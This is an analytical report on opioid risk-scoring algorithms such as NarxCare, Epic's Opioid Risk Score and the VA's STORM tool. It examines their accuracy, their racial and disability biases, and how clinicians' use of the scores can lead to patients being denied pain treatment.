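In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner said to her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." If she remembers correctly, the nurse practitioner treated the score as decisive, which Bamboo Health tells clinicians not to do.

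Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, had taken buprenorphine for years when his pharmacy stopped stocking it in 2018. A Walmart, two branches of CVS and three of Walgreens turned him away. At a Publix he showed the pharmacist his LinkedIn page before explaining the problem. She looked him up, saw a very high Overdose Risk Score and filled the prescription anyway. His score was high because version 1 counted addiction medicines towards a patient's total opioid dose. It is less clear why the other six pharmacies refused him. Ward noticed that the staff's manner changed once they had his driving licence, but he couldn't work out why, and pharmacies can have reasons other than a score to turn away a new buprenorphine customer.

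Accounts like these show that the score can contribute to a refusal, but not how often it does. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the early reports as anecdotal. Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that reports of denied pain treatment were "mounting", but they cited only commentary and journalism, with no count of cases.

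### Patients whose scores are too high

Better evidence about which patients the score misclassifies comes from the questionnaire study that Bamboo Health cites in support of NarxCare. In *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program clinical opioid risk metric*, Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) recruited adults who were collecting opioids at 19 pharmacies of a national chain in Ohio and Indiana. The table groups them by narcotic score and by their answers about substance use, and gives each group as a share of all participants. The last figure is 100% minus the other three.

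| | Low risk on the questionnaire | Moderate or high risk on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Low narcotic score | 37% | 13.4% |
| Moderate or high narcotic score | 17.2% | about 32% |

About 32% of people with low-risk answers had a moderate or high score, and about 29% of those with riskier answers had a low score. Buonora and colleagues report these two kinds of error as 17% and 13% because they calculate them as shares of everyone in the study.

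The people with wrongly raised scores had about three times the odds of reporting a disability, and they reported worse general health and more severe pain. Buonora and colleagues also found that widowed, retired and on-leave participants were among those most likely to have scores that were too high. Some participants may have hidden their drug use from the researchers, so a few of the scores counted as false positives may have been correct. The pattern still makes sense, because people in constant pain fill more prescriptions.

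Cochran and colleagues still judged the score a useful first screen and gave its accuracy as 86.5%. That figure holds only if the false positives count as successes. The researchers reasoned that flagging these people was still useful because they needed help with unmanaged pain. Flagging them would help if it led a pharmacist to ask about their pain, but a pharmacist who refused the prescription would be withholding pain relief from people whose pain was already badly controlled. Bamboo Health's *Pharmacy Validation Study NarxCare One Pager* (2022), which cites the study, includes the company's usual warning against refusing a medicine on the score alone.

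People with wrongly low scores reported more past overdoses and more use of other substances, neither of which appears in pharmacy records. A doctor who took a low score as reassurance would miss some of the patients who most needed naloxone.

Prescription data can also easily make cancer patients look like people who misuse or sell drugs. Buonora and colleagues cite a study of such data in which 20% of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping" had a cancer diagnosis. That study didn't use NarxCare's formula, so the 20% is not NarxCare's error rate. But Narx Scores rise with the number of prescribers and pharmacies, and without diagnoses the software can't distinguish a patient who has an oncologist, a surgeon and a palliative care doctor from someone collecting pills to sell.

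Appriss told WIRED that its algorithm focuses on rapid changes and gives less weight to patients who have been stable on several medicines for a long time. But the formulas it has published since then do little to keep these patients' scores down. A steady high dose counts in all four time windows of the Narx Score. Long-term opioid use lowers Version 2 of the Overdose Risk Score, but that input has less than 1% of the weight.

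### Race, sex and neighbourhood

*Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, a 2024 conference abstract by Wang, Snell and colleagues, used California PDMP data from 2010 to 2022 to study how often patients had three or more prescribers, or prescriptions that overlapped for more than seven days in a month. Both patterns were more common in postcodes with more older people, disabled people, renters and people with low incomes or little education. Areas with more white, Pacific Islander, Native American and Hispanic residents had more patients with multiple prescribers, but areas with more Asian and Hispanic residents had fewer overlapping prescriptions.

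The abstract's conclusion that the two features produce "biased predictions" goes further than the data allow. The researchers measured how common the patterns were in different neighbourhoods, but didn't calculate anyone's score or check who later came to harm. Neighbourhood patterns also may not hold for individuals, since a disabled person in a mostly white postcode may not be white. The multiple-prescriber result matters for the Narx Scores, which use the number of prescribers, but not directly for version 2 of the Overdose Risk Score, which doesn't. The findings on age and disability are more convincing because they agree with what Cochran and colleagues found in individual patients.

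The best-known legal argument about discrimination comes from Jennifer Oliva, a health law scholar then at Seton Hall University. *Dosing Discrimination* argues that a score can reproduce inequalities of race, class and gender without using any of them as an input. Rural patients travel further for care, which can look like doctor shopping. Police arrest Black people more often, so criminal records would raise their scores. Women are more likely to report sexual abuse and seek help for it, so a history of trauma would raise their scores.

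The published formulas use none of this information, though the logic is sound. Oliva relied on marketing in which Appriss said that the model might draw on data from outside the PDMP. The company later told WIRED that no state had chosen to add any. Some states keep drug convictions in their PDMPs, but convictions are not among the listed inputs either. Pozzi's claim, based on Oliva, that women will "by default" have higher scores than men is therefore wrong for the published models, and Version 2 adds points for being male.

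Racial bias could also lower Black patients' scores, rather than raise them as Oliva feared. WIRED notes that doctors are more likely to deny pain medicine to Black patients, and people who receive fewer prescriptions tend to have lower scores. Those lower scores would reflect undertreatment, not fairness. Settling the question would require scores for individual patients whose race is known, and McElfresh and colleagues found no such analysis in 2023. Oliva's argument is stronger for disability and complex illness, where prescription counts alone are enough to raise scores. Appriss told WIRED that it made no adjustment for possible bias in its source data.

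### Why a clinician might follow the score

A doctor who sees a high score next to a patient's weight and allergies could open the full record and ask about it, but many have reasons not to risk prescribing. According to Kabella and colleagues, 48 states require prescribers, pharmacists or both to check the PDMP. WIRED reports that clinicians who fail to check can lose their licences, and that police in some states can read the data without a warrant. Sarah Wakeman, an addiction doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital who uses NarxCare, told the magazine that prescribers are "very fearful of being called out".

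Their fear has some basis. Local and federal officers raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Monroe, Michigan, in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. He lost his licence a year later and faced federal charges in 2018. A jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023, but he was still trying to get his licence back when KFF Health News spoke to him that year. Pompy believes that data systems helped make him a target. The American Medical Association has complained that unreviewed algorithms lead to the immediate suspension of doctors' prescribing rights without due process.

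The software that flags doctors is separate from NarxCare. Qlarant, a Maryland company that works with the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, sells one such product and says it can analyse court, property and prison records as well as prescriptions. Its chief technology officer told KFF Health News that there would always be "some percentage of error". A doctor who knows that someone may be scoring her prescribing has good reason to avoid patients with high NarxCare scores.

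Doctors take a greater risk by prescribing opioids to a patient with a high score than by refusing. If a patient with a score of 650 dies after a doctor prescribes, an investigator can point to the score on her screen, but she is unlikely to face any consequences for refusing a patient who would have been fine. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court made it harder to convict doctors for prescribing by requiring proof that they knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorised. Buonora and colleagues report that many clinicians have still cut opioids abruptly or stopped them.

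Pharmacists have even less information, since they may know nothing about a customer beyond the prescription and what's on the screen. Kabella and colleagues found testimony from a 2021 trial in which a senior pharmacy director worried that pharmacists would make "knee-jerk" decisions from the score alone. The director knew the work well, and the prediction fits Ward's experience, but it doesn't measure how pharmacists actually use the score.

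A patient who loses one doctor may struggle to find another. WIRED cites research showing that about 43% of US clinics refuse new patients who need opioids, whatever their score. A year after her hospital stay, Kathryn had no doctor except her psychiatrist and was still trying to clear her record. Appriss left states to handle complaints, and some did not allow corrections. Some states require an animal symbol beside veterinary prescriptions on the screen, but the prescriptions apparently still count towards the owner's score.

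### What happens when opioids stop

The most dangerous response to a high score is probably to stop prescribing opioids to someone who has taken them for years. A *forced taper*, a dose reduction that the doctor imposes without the patient's agreement, can cause withdrawal and bring back the original pain. Some patients then turn to illegal drugs, which now often contain fentanyl. Bev Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a patient group, told KFF Health News that some members describe the choice as "either suicide or the streets".

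Buonora and colleagues report that forced tapers and dismissal from a practice are both associated with more overdoses, and they cite a 2020 study of US veterans that examined deaths from overdose and suicide after opioid treatment stopped. According to WIRED, ending a long-term prescription without effective alternative care is associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death. These findings are observational, and doctors may be quicker to stop opioids in patients who already show signs of trouble, so some of the extra deaths might have happened anyway.

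Even a much smaller increase in risk would matter, because so few flagged patients would otherwise overdose. Suppose an insurer flags 20,060 long-term opioid patients, of whom 80 would overdose in the next year if nothing changed. If doctors stopped everyone's opioids and this tripled the risk, 240 would overdose instead of 80. If it raised the risk by only 10%, 88 would. For the policy to save lives, stopping opioids would have to lower the risk on average, but the research suggests that it raises the risk.

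### Do the checks work?

Supporters of PDMPs have a reasonable case. A doctor who checks the database may discover that a patient already has a benzodiazepine from another prescriber, or that someone used a stolen identity to get a string of prescriptions. In surveys mentioned by WIRED, doctors said they valued the databases but found some too slow to read, a problem NarxCare solves. According to KFF Health News, research links database tracking to fewer opioid prescriptions, but the evidence is mixed on whether it has curbed the epidemic.

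Fewer prescriptions are not a benefit in themselves. The economist Angela Kilby used insurance claims from 38 states that introduced PDMPs at different times between 2004 and 2014. Medical spending rose, hospital patients had more pain and workers missed more days, although she had expected less prescribing to make people healthier and more productive. The staggered dates make her result more persuasive than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the period ended just as fentanyl was spreading.

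Appriss has offered some evidence on NarxCare itself. Its manager of data science said at a webinar that opioid prescribing fell about 10% faster in six states after they adopted the software. The company also said that buprenorphine prescriptions had increased in areas that used it. The increase is some evidence against the fear that pharmacists routinely refuse the drug because of the score, but total prescriptions could rise even if pharmacists refused many patients. When asked whether the company was measuring effects on patients' lives, the manager said it was looking for data that would allow it to.

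Kilby later built her own model to imitate the Overdose Risk Score, using insurance claims from about 7 million people. It produced the familiar false positives, since only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. She also found that patients with high scores were no more likely than others to avoid addiction if a doctor withheld the next prescription. Better accuracy would not fix this, because a risk score doesn't estimate what difference a prescription will make, which is what a doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs to know. For example, someone who has taken opioids safely for ten years may have many risk factors and gain nothing from a refusal, while the decision may matter for a teenager with an almost empty record.

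No study has yet isolated how often the score itself causes a refusal, and Kabella and colleagues still called the clinical impact of such tools unclear in 2025. Appriss's 10% figure comes closest, but it covers all prescribing and combines the effects of the score, the timeline and easier access to records. A researcher could better measure the score's effect by giving some clinicians the full NarxCare screen and others the same screen without the numbers, then comparing what they prescribe.

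### Is the score believed over the patient?

No blood test can measure pain, so doctors often have to decide whether to believe a patient's account of it. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that risk scores distort this judgement. She draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone too little credibility. Listeners rely on what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, such as social standing, and Pozzi argues that doctors now treat the score as one of these markers. A high score makes a patient less believable to them, although it reflects patterns in a population and may reveal little about the individual. Pozzi considers this loss of credibility a wrong in itself, separate from the harm of untreated pain.

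Pozzi's evidence only weakly supports her claim. She relies on interviews in which clinicians described how they used the prescription records in PDMP reports, not scores. One clinician called it "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the report secret from patients. Another would leave the room, check the report, and confront anyone who seemed to be lying. This is an unpleasant way to treat patients, but a record showing three other opioid prescriptions is a legitimate reason to doubt someone who has just denied having any. Pozzi accepts that a doctor may disbelieve a patient for good reasons.

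Pozzi's argument works better for the score than for the prescription record. A patient can explain individual prescriptions, such as one for a dog or one after an operation, but can't explain a score of 650 that way unless the doctor opens the record behind it. NarxCare puts the record on the same screen as the score, so a doctor can check it, as the Publix pharmacist did. That counts against Pozzi's suggestion that individual clinicians are in no position to look past the score. But Ward had first shown the pharmacist his professional profile. He seems to have needed another marker of trustworthiness to offset the score, and many patients don't have one to offer.

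Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, replies that doctors were unfair to patients long before they had software. Schechtman's experience supports this. In 2017, when she was in hospital with kidney stones, a doctor refused her intravenous painkillers after learning that she had been sexually abused as a child, which he said put her at higher risk of addiction. Her account mentions no NarxCare score. Burns argues that a model can be more consistent than a doctor and that outsiders can inspect it for bias, which they can't do with a person's mind. He concedes that current PDMP models may not meet this standard.

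Pozzi's best answer is that a patient who meets one prejudiced doctor can try another, but doctors at the next clinic will see the same high score. Pharmacists at three different chains turned Ward away. Burns is right that a well-built and open model could reduce unfairness, but he is defending a system that doctors do not yet have. On the evidence so far, Pozzi has identified a real danger but has not shown how common it is.

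### From overdose risk to surgical outcomes

Surgeons have started to use the score to predict the results of surgery, which its makers did not design it to do. Khan, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, studied 5,424 hip replacement patients at the Cleveland Clinic. They compared preoperative Overdose Risk Scores with patients' own reports of pain, function and satisfaction a year after the operation. Compared with patients who scored zero, those who scored 100 to 199 had 1.58 times the odds of being dissatisfied and 1.91 times the odds of missing a worthwhile improvement in pain. For scores of 500 or more, the odds of missing that improvement were 4.33 times as high, though only 72 patients scored that high.

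The researchers want surgeons to use the score to start a conversation about recovery and to arrange extra help with pain. This is sensible, and the score doesn't need to be as accurate for this as it does for predicting a death. But a surgeon may read a high score as a reason not to operate. Patients with higher scores had much worse hip pain to begin with. On a scale where 100 means no symptoms, the median was 22.5 for those with scores above 500 and 40 for those with scores of zero. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but a score that rises with pain will tend to single out the people who most want the operation.

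The median Overdose Risk Score also rose after routine hip replacement, from 110 before surgery to 280 three to six months later, and it was still 280 at one year. Khan and colleagues attribute part of the rise to ordinary painkillers after surgery, and part may come from lasting pain or from medicines that patients already took. The next doctor or pharmacist to look up one of these patients would see the higher score.

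## Epic's opioid score and other models built on medical records

Unlike NarxCare, a model built into a clinic's electronic health record (EHR) can use diagnoses, past visits and sometimes doctors' and nurses' notes, so it can account for mental illness and earlier overdoses. But an EHR contains little about a patient's housing, money or use of illegal drugs.

Clinics mainly adopt these models to find patients who might want treatment for opioid use disorder. But the alert often appears to the doctor who decides on the patient's next opioid prescription, and that doctor can also treat it as a reason to refuse.

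### Epic's score in three health systems

Epic's software had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The company developed its Opioid Risk Score in 2019 to identify primary care patients who will overdose or receive an OUD diagnosis within a year. It trained the model on data from 2015 to 2018, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. The first outside test was not published until February 2026.

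Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*. They followed 704,764 patients aged 18 to 75 who had visited a primary care clinic between April 2021 and December 2022 and had no OUD diagnosis. The 92 clinics belonged to three health systems, in Pennsylvania, in Minneapolis and along the Minnesota-North Dakota border. The researchers took each patient's first score from the software and checked what happened over the next 12 months.

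| | Overdose or OUD diagnosis | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Classified as low risk | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,402 | 704,764 |

(The published subtotals add up to four patients too many, so the "Neither" column here comes from subtraction.)

The score had a specificity of 99.6% but a sensitivity of 7.8%, so it missed 92% of the patients who overdosed or received a diagnosis. Its positive predictive value was 6.9%, or about 13 wrong flags for each right one. The false positive rate was 0.35%. Anson, in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, gives it as 92.2%, which is the share of cases missed.

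A PPV of 6.9% is high for this field. Flagged patients were 22 times as likely as unflagged ones to overdose or receive a diagnosis. Epic designed the score so that about one flag in ten would be right, and the actual rate was fairly close, at one in 14. Hooker told Filter that even one in ten is too low for clinicians, who want to know that a tool isn't wasting their time.

The low-risk label would have given doctors hardly any reason to worry less about a patient. About 3.4 in every 1,000 patients in the study overdosed or received a diagnosis, compared with 3.1 in every 1,000 of those the software classified as low risk.

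### How a good ranking can miss 92% of cases

The same model had a C statistic of 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent. This means that the average patient who went on to overdose or receive a diagnosis scored higher than 81.5% of the patients who did not. The other 18.5%, about 130,000 people, ranked above that average patient. Epic's cut-off flagged only 2,665 patients, so even with a high C statistic, the average affected patient scored far below it.

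A lower cut-off would catch more cases but also flag more unaffected patients. A standard simplification for estimating both effects is to assume that the scores of affected and unaffected patients form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give a C statistic of 0.815. At Epic's actual false positive rate, these curves predict a sensitivity of 7.7%, almost exactly what the researchers found. The last three rows of the table use the same curves to estimate the results of lower cut-offs.

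| Unaffected patients flagged | Cases caught, out of 2,362 | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% (actual result) | 185 | 2,480 | 6.9% |
| 5% | about 830 | about 35,000 | 2.3% |
| 10% | about 1,170 | about 70,000 | 1.6% |
| 20% | about 1,570 | about 140,000 | 1.1% |

To catch half the cases, the clinics would have had to wrongly flag about 70,000 people. Filter suggests that Epic could reduce its tolerance for false positives, but a stricter cut-off would miss more than the 92% of cases already missed. Only a model that ranked patients better could reduce both false positives and missed cases. The study had 2,665 flags and 2,362 cases, so a perfect model could have caught every case without flagging more people.

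Epic's other prediction tools rank patients less well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients, and none of the tools had an average C statistic above 0.79. The sepsis model scored 0.65. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and adapt its tools locally. But hospitals used the opioid score for years before anyone published a local validation of it.

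The outcome Epic chose creates further problems. These data show OUD only if a clinician diagnosed and recorded it, so some of the 2,480 "wrong" flags may belong to people with an undiagnosed disorder. Combining diagnosis with overdose also excludes everyone who already has an OUD diagnosis, although many of them are at high risk of overdose. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist, told Anson that he objected to the combination because some people overdose without having OUD, even when taking their medicine exactly as prescribed.

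### A newer model from Florida

A model can catch far more cases than Epic's if it flags far more people. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict the Risk* (Al Faysal, Lo-Ciganic and colleagues, 2026) used records from OneFlorida+, a research network covering Florida and three nearby states. The researchers selected 182,083 adults who had received an opioid prescription between 2017 and 2022 and excluded people with cancer or a previous diagnosis of OUD. Every three months, the model uses a patient's latest visits, diagnoses and prescriptions to predict whether the patient will receive a first OUD diagnosis in the next three months. The best version was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

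The model had a C statistic of 0.879 on Florida patients held out of training. The top tenth of scores included 218 of the 323 new cases (68%) and 6,478 people who received no diagnosis, a PPV of 3.3%. So the model caught nearly nine times the share of cases that Epic's did, with a PPV half as high. Much of this difference comes from the cut-off, since Epic's model flagged fewer than four patients in every 1,000. The two tests also covered different patients and periods. Everyone in the Florida study had received an opioid prescription, and the model predicted diagnoses only three months ahead.

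The researchers then ran the model unchanged on 129,215 patients at UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh. The C statistic fell to 0.756 and the PPV of the top tenth to 2.5%. They call this a successful validation, and the model was still clearly better than chance. But the base rate of new diagnoses in the three-month prediction window was 0.58%, so a PPV of 2.5% means that the top tenth caught fewer than half of the cases, compared with the advertised 68%.

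Al Faysal and colleagues also checked whether the model missed people in some groups more often than in others, which developers seldom do. They divided one group's false negative rate by another's and counted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable. They report acceptable ratios for race, age and sex in their abstract, but their own figures support this only for race and sex.

The ratio for sex was 0.91. The ratio for patients aged 18 to 34 compared with those over 65 was 0.74, outside the limit, because the model missed older patients more often. The ratio for Black patients compared with White patients was 1.23, just within the limit. At that ratio, if the model missed 31 of every 100 White patients with new OUD, it would miss 38 of every 100 Black patients with new OUD. The top tenth included only 41 Black patients with OUD, so the true ratio could easily be on either side of the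 limit. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that the model missed Black patients more often at most cut-offs.

Newer technology still performs worse for older patients. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* describes a test of language models on discharge summaries from an Australian hospital. The best model identified 88% of people who injected drugs among patients under 52, but only 54% among older patients.

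### Missed Black patients in hospital notes

The best-known example of a model missing more cases in one racial group is a program that searches hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse, such as the word "heroin". It detects current misuse rather than predicting future misuse. *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (Thompson et al., 2021) tested the program on records from two health systems, including almost 54,000 from a hospital where the developers had not trained it. The program missed 32% of Black patients with opioid misuse, compared with 17% of White patients.

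The Black patients the program missed had higher predicted risks of death and readmission than the White patients it missed, and a higher predicted risk of death than the Black patients it identified. If hospitals had used the program to decide who should see an addiction specialist, it would have passed over some of the sickest patients.

Thompson and colleagues removed the gap by recalibrating the scores after training, without rebuilding the program. The effect is like giving Black patients a lower cut-off. Of every 100 Black patients with opioid misuse, 32 scored below the original cut-off. Lowering it enough to flag 15 of those 32 leaves 17 missed, the same as for White patients. The lower cut-off will also flag some Black patients who do not misuse opioids, but the researchers found that other error rates barely changed.

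The program separates patients well, with a C statistic of 0.99 in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, so few unaffected patients have scores near the cut-off and the correction added few false alarms. The same correction to a model like Epic's would produce far more. The correction also can't help patients whose notes contain nothing about drugs because nobody asked them about drug use.

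The developers soon produced a better version, which also detects misuse of alcohol and other drugs. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports false negative rates of 18% to 19% in both Black and White patients. The new version's PPV for opioid misuse was 76%, about eleven times that of Epic's score, because finding a problem that someone has written down is much easier than predicting one. This also limits what the model adds, since 90% of the patients it identified already had a diagnosis code for substance misuse from the same hospital stay.

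### How the outcome label can reverse a bias

*Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2020) showed why it can be wrong to conclude that medical models miss Black patients and need lower cut-offs for them. The study used Medicaid claims from 2013 to 2017 for 42,525 Black and White patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. In the year after diagnosis, 24.1% of the White patients received medication for it, compared with 8.6% of the Black patients.

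The researchers imagined a clinic with too few treatment places that would offer them to the patients a model marked as high risk, so being flagged would be an advantage. The claims data didn't record which patients most needed treatment, so the researchers trained four models, each to predict a different substitute for need: total healthcare costs, the cost of emergency room visits, the cost of emergency psychiatric admissions, and the number of psychiatric diagnoses.

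Models trained on total or emergency room costs favoured Black patients, while those trained on the two psychiatric labels favoured White patients. The averages help explain why. Black patients' care cost $24,300 in the year after diagnosis, compared with $14,900 for White patients, but Black patients had slightly fewer psychiatric diagnoses (1.1 compared with 1.3). A model trained on costs will therefore tend to rank Black patients higher, and one trained on psychiatric diagnoses will tend to rank them lower. Neither type of label is a neutral measure of need, since patients must see a doctor to receive a diagnosis or incur costs.

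Whether a model appeared biased also depended on the fairness measure. For the model trained on emergency room costs, comparing the share of each group flagged indicated bias, but comparing sensitivity showed little sign of it. When the team corrected the total-cost model, the gap in sensitivity fell from 14 points to 5 because the model caught 37 more high-cost White patients and 8 fewer high-cost Black patients. The model became fairer by this measure, but it is hard to see that as progress in a population where Black patients received medication about a third as often as White patients.

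These data are old, but recent studies show the same dependence on the label. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model to predict who would drop out, using 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for OUD between 2015 and 2019. The best model had a C statistic of only 0.69. Among patients who did not drop out, the models wrongly predicted dropout 25 to 30 percentage points more often for Black patients.

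The actual difference between the groups was much smaller, with about 60% of Black patients' episodes ending in dropout compared with 53% of White patients'. Because roughly half of all patients drop out, many predictions probably fall close to the cut-off, where even a small increase for race can change the prediction to dropout. Black patients were also more likely to stay in treatment for over 180 days (43% compared with 38%). This is possible because someone who stops attending after eight months counts as both a dropout and a long stay. Whether a clinic would see Black patients as better or worse prospects than White patients therefore depends on whether it predicts six months of treatment or dropout.

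Separate cut-offs for each race reduced the racial gap in the best model's false positive rate from 27 percentage points to 1, partly by wrongly flagging more White patients. In some tests, the corrections raised error rates in both groups. The pattern was similar in data from 2020 to 2023.

*Development and evaluation of a machine learning model to predict acute care* (Xue, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predicted hospital and emergency visits for OUD among 20,983 Pennsylvania Medicaid patients in a treatment programme. The best model had 68% sensitivity and an 8.3% PPV. It missed fewer cases among ethnic minority patients than among White patients but raised more false alarms about them, the reverse of the imbalance that Thompson and colleagues found.

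A model that seems fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested a model of prolonged opioid use on the records of 397,150 veterans. The model had seemed fair where they built it. On the veterans' records, its C statistic fell from 0.74 to 0.70, and its usefulness to different groups of patients changed.

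### An offer of treatment or a refusal of pain relief

The same error can do very different harm depending on how a doctor responds to the flag.

| | Flag leads to an offer of treatment | Flag leads to refusal of pain relief |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | The patient gets no offer and may overdose untreated | The patient keeps the prescription, but the doctor may see no need for naloxone |
| False alarm | An unnecessary conversation, and perhaps a lasting label in the record | Untreated pain, and possibly withdrawal or a turn to illegal drugs |

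Al Faysal and colleagues put numbers on the trade-off with a standard measure called *net benefit*:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − w × (false positives ÷ patients)

Here w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching one case. The chosen cut-off implies that w is about 1/110, so 110 false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching one case. In every 1,000 patients, the model catches 3.6 cases and raises 107 false alarms, which cancel out the benefit of about one of those cases. The net benefit is equivalent to catching 2.6 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms, about half of what a perfect model could achieve.

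It is reasonable to weight the harm of a false alarm at 1/110 of the benefit of catching a case if a flag leads to a follow-up call or a review of the patient's medicines. The researchers defend their low PPV only for supportive responses like these, and they warn against refusing to prescribe opioids or stopping them abruptly. The model does more harm than good overall if the weight exceeds about 1/30. If wrongly losing pain relief had a weight of 1/10, the net benefit would be −7.1 per 1,000.

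Even that calculation overstates the benefit of refusal, because it assumes that a correct flag helps the patient. Stopping a long-term opioid prescription is associated with more overdoses, so a patient who really is at high risk may also be worse off after being flagged.

The way clinics use a flag also determines which group a biased model hurts. If a flag leads to an offer of treatment, the 32% miss rate that Thompson and colleagues found deprives Black patients of care. The extra false alarms that Xue and colleagues found among minority patients would then lead to unneeded help, but they would lead to more untreated pain if doctors responded to flags by refusing painkillers. Park and colleagues gave little weight to false positives because they assumed that a flag would lead only to treatment. A hospital can't rely on that assumption unless it controls what its doctors do with the flag.

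Nicole Fitzgerald, a drug-trends researcher at Columbia University, told Filter that these methods currently show more promise for populations than for individuals. A false alarm from wastewater testing might lead a health department to hand out unneeded naloxone, while one in a medical record could leave a patient without pain treatment.

Supporters assume that offers of help are harmless, and some evidence supports this. Rossom, Haapala and colleagues surveyed primary care patients, half of whom had discussed opioids during their visit. Of those who had, 84% felt the conversation was handled sensitively. People who felt accused may have been less willing to answer a survey from their clinic, so the true share could be lower.

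It is less certain whether flags lead to more treatment. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) studied a note-reading screener at the University of Wisconsin's hospital that recommended an addiction consultation for each flagged patient. Over eight months, doctors saw 4,328 alerts about 157 hospital stays and dismissed about 90% of the alerts without giving a reason. Of all patients, 1.51% saw an addiction specialist, compared with 1.35% in earlier periods, and 0.71% received medication for OUD, compared with 0.76%. Both differences could be due to chance.

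After the hospital introduced an AI screener for opioid use disorder, 30-day readmissions among patients who saw a specialist fell from 13.7% to 7.9%. The 2024 paper by Afshar and colleagues compares everyone who saw a specialist before and after the change, but the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* presents the figures as a comparison between patients identified by the software and patients referred by doctors. Only 34 of the 267 consultations after the change came directly from an alert. At the old rate, about five of those 34 patients would have been readmitted, so preventing all five could not explain the roughly 16 readmissions that Afshar and colleagues estimate the hospital avoided. The alerts may have prompted other consultations indirectly, or something else may have changed.

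A randomised trial at UPMC, described in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad et al., 2026), should provide better evidence. Every week, a model calculates each eligible patient's overdose risk and classifies the highest scorers as at elevated risk. The researchers will compare prescribing between groups of clinics. The main result is a score that gives a patient one point for having a naloxone prescription, one for an average opioid dose of 50 MME a day or less, and one for not taking opioids and benzodiazepines together. A doctor who abruptly cut a long-term patient's dose from 90 MME to 40 would improve that score. The trial also counts emergency visits and hospital stays, including those for overdoses, which will be a better guide to whether the flags helped.

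## The US veterans' health system: a score that triggers a human review

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) ranks patients with opioid prescriptions by risk, using its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), and requires a team of clinicians to review the treatment of those with the highest scores. In the VHA's randomised trial of this requirement, patients covered by it seemed less likely to die than similar patients who were not, but they had just as many recorded overdoses and accidents.

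### What STORM predicts and what clinicians see

STORM estimates a patient's chance of having an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. *Development and applications of the Veterans Health Administration's Stratification Tool* (2017) reports that the developers trained it on 1,135,601 patients who had VHA opioid prescriptions in the 2010 financial year, 2.1% of whom had such an event in the following year. The model's C statistic was above 0.80 in both the training and the test data.

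*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) lists STORM's inputs as demographics, earlier overdoses or suicide-related events, prescriptions, substance use and mental health disorders, and other illnesses. NarxCare uses only the prescriptions and a few personal details. STORM's dashboard updates every night and shows the patient's risk as a percentage and as a level from "low" to "very high". It also shows the risk factors behind the estimate, upcoming appointments, and which protective measures the patient has already received, such as a naloxone kit.

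In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient STORM rated "very high" risk. At first this meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1% of scores. The review team must include an addiction or mental health clinician, and may add a pharmacist, a pain specialist or the patient's primary care doctor. The team checks the patient's prescriptions and risk factors, decides for itself whether to recommend anything further, and records the decision in a standard note.

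### How accurate is the score?

The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) profiled the tool in *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022). AHRQ reports that the 100,000 patients with the highest scores, 8.8% of the total, included 50.2% of those who had an event. It also says the model incorrectly identified only 7.9% of this high-risk group, which is wrong. About 23,800 patients had an event, so the top 100,000 included roughly 12,000 of them and 88,000 people who had none, a positive predictive value of 12%. The 7.9% is the false positive rate, the share of all patients without an event who were in the top group.

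STORM's PPV of 12% is higher than the 6.9% for Epic's score, but the outcome STORM predicted was about six times as common, which makes a higher PPV easier to achieve.
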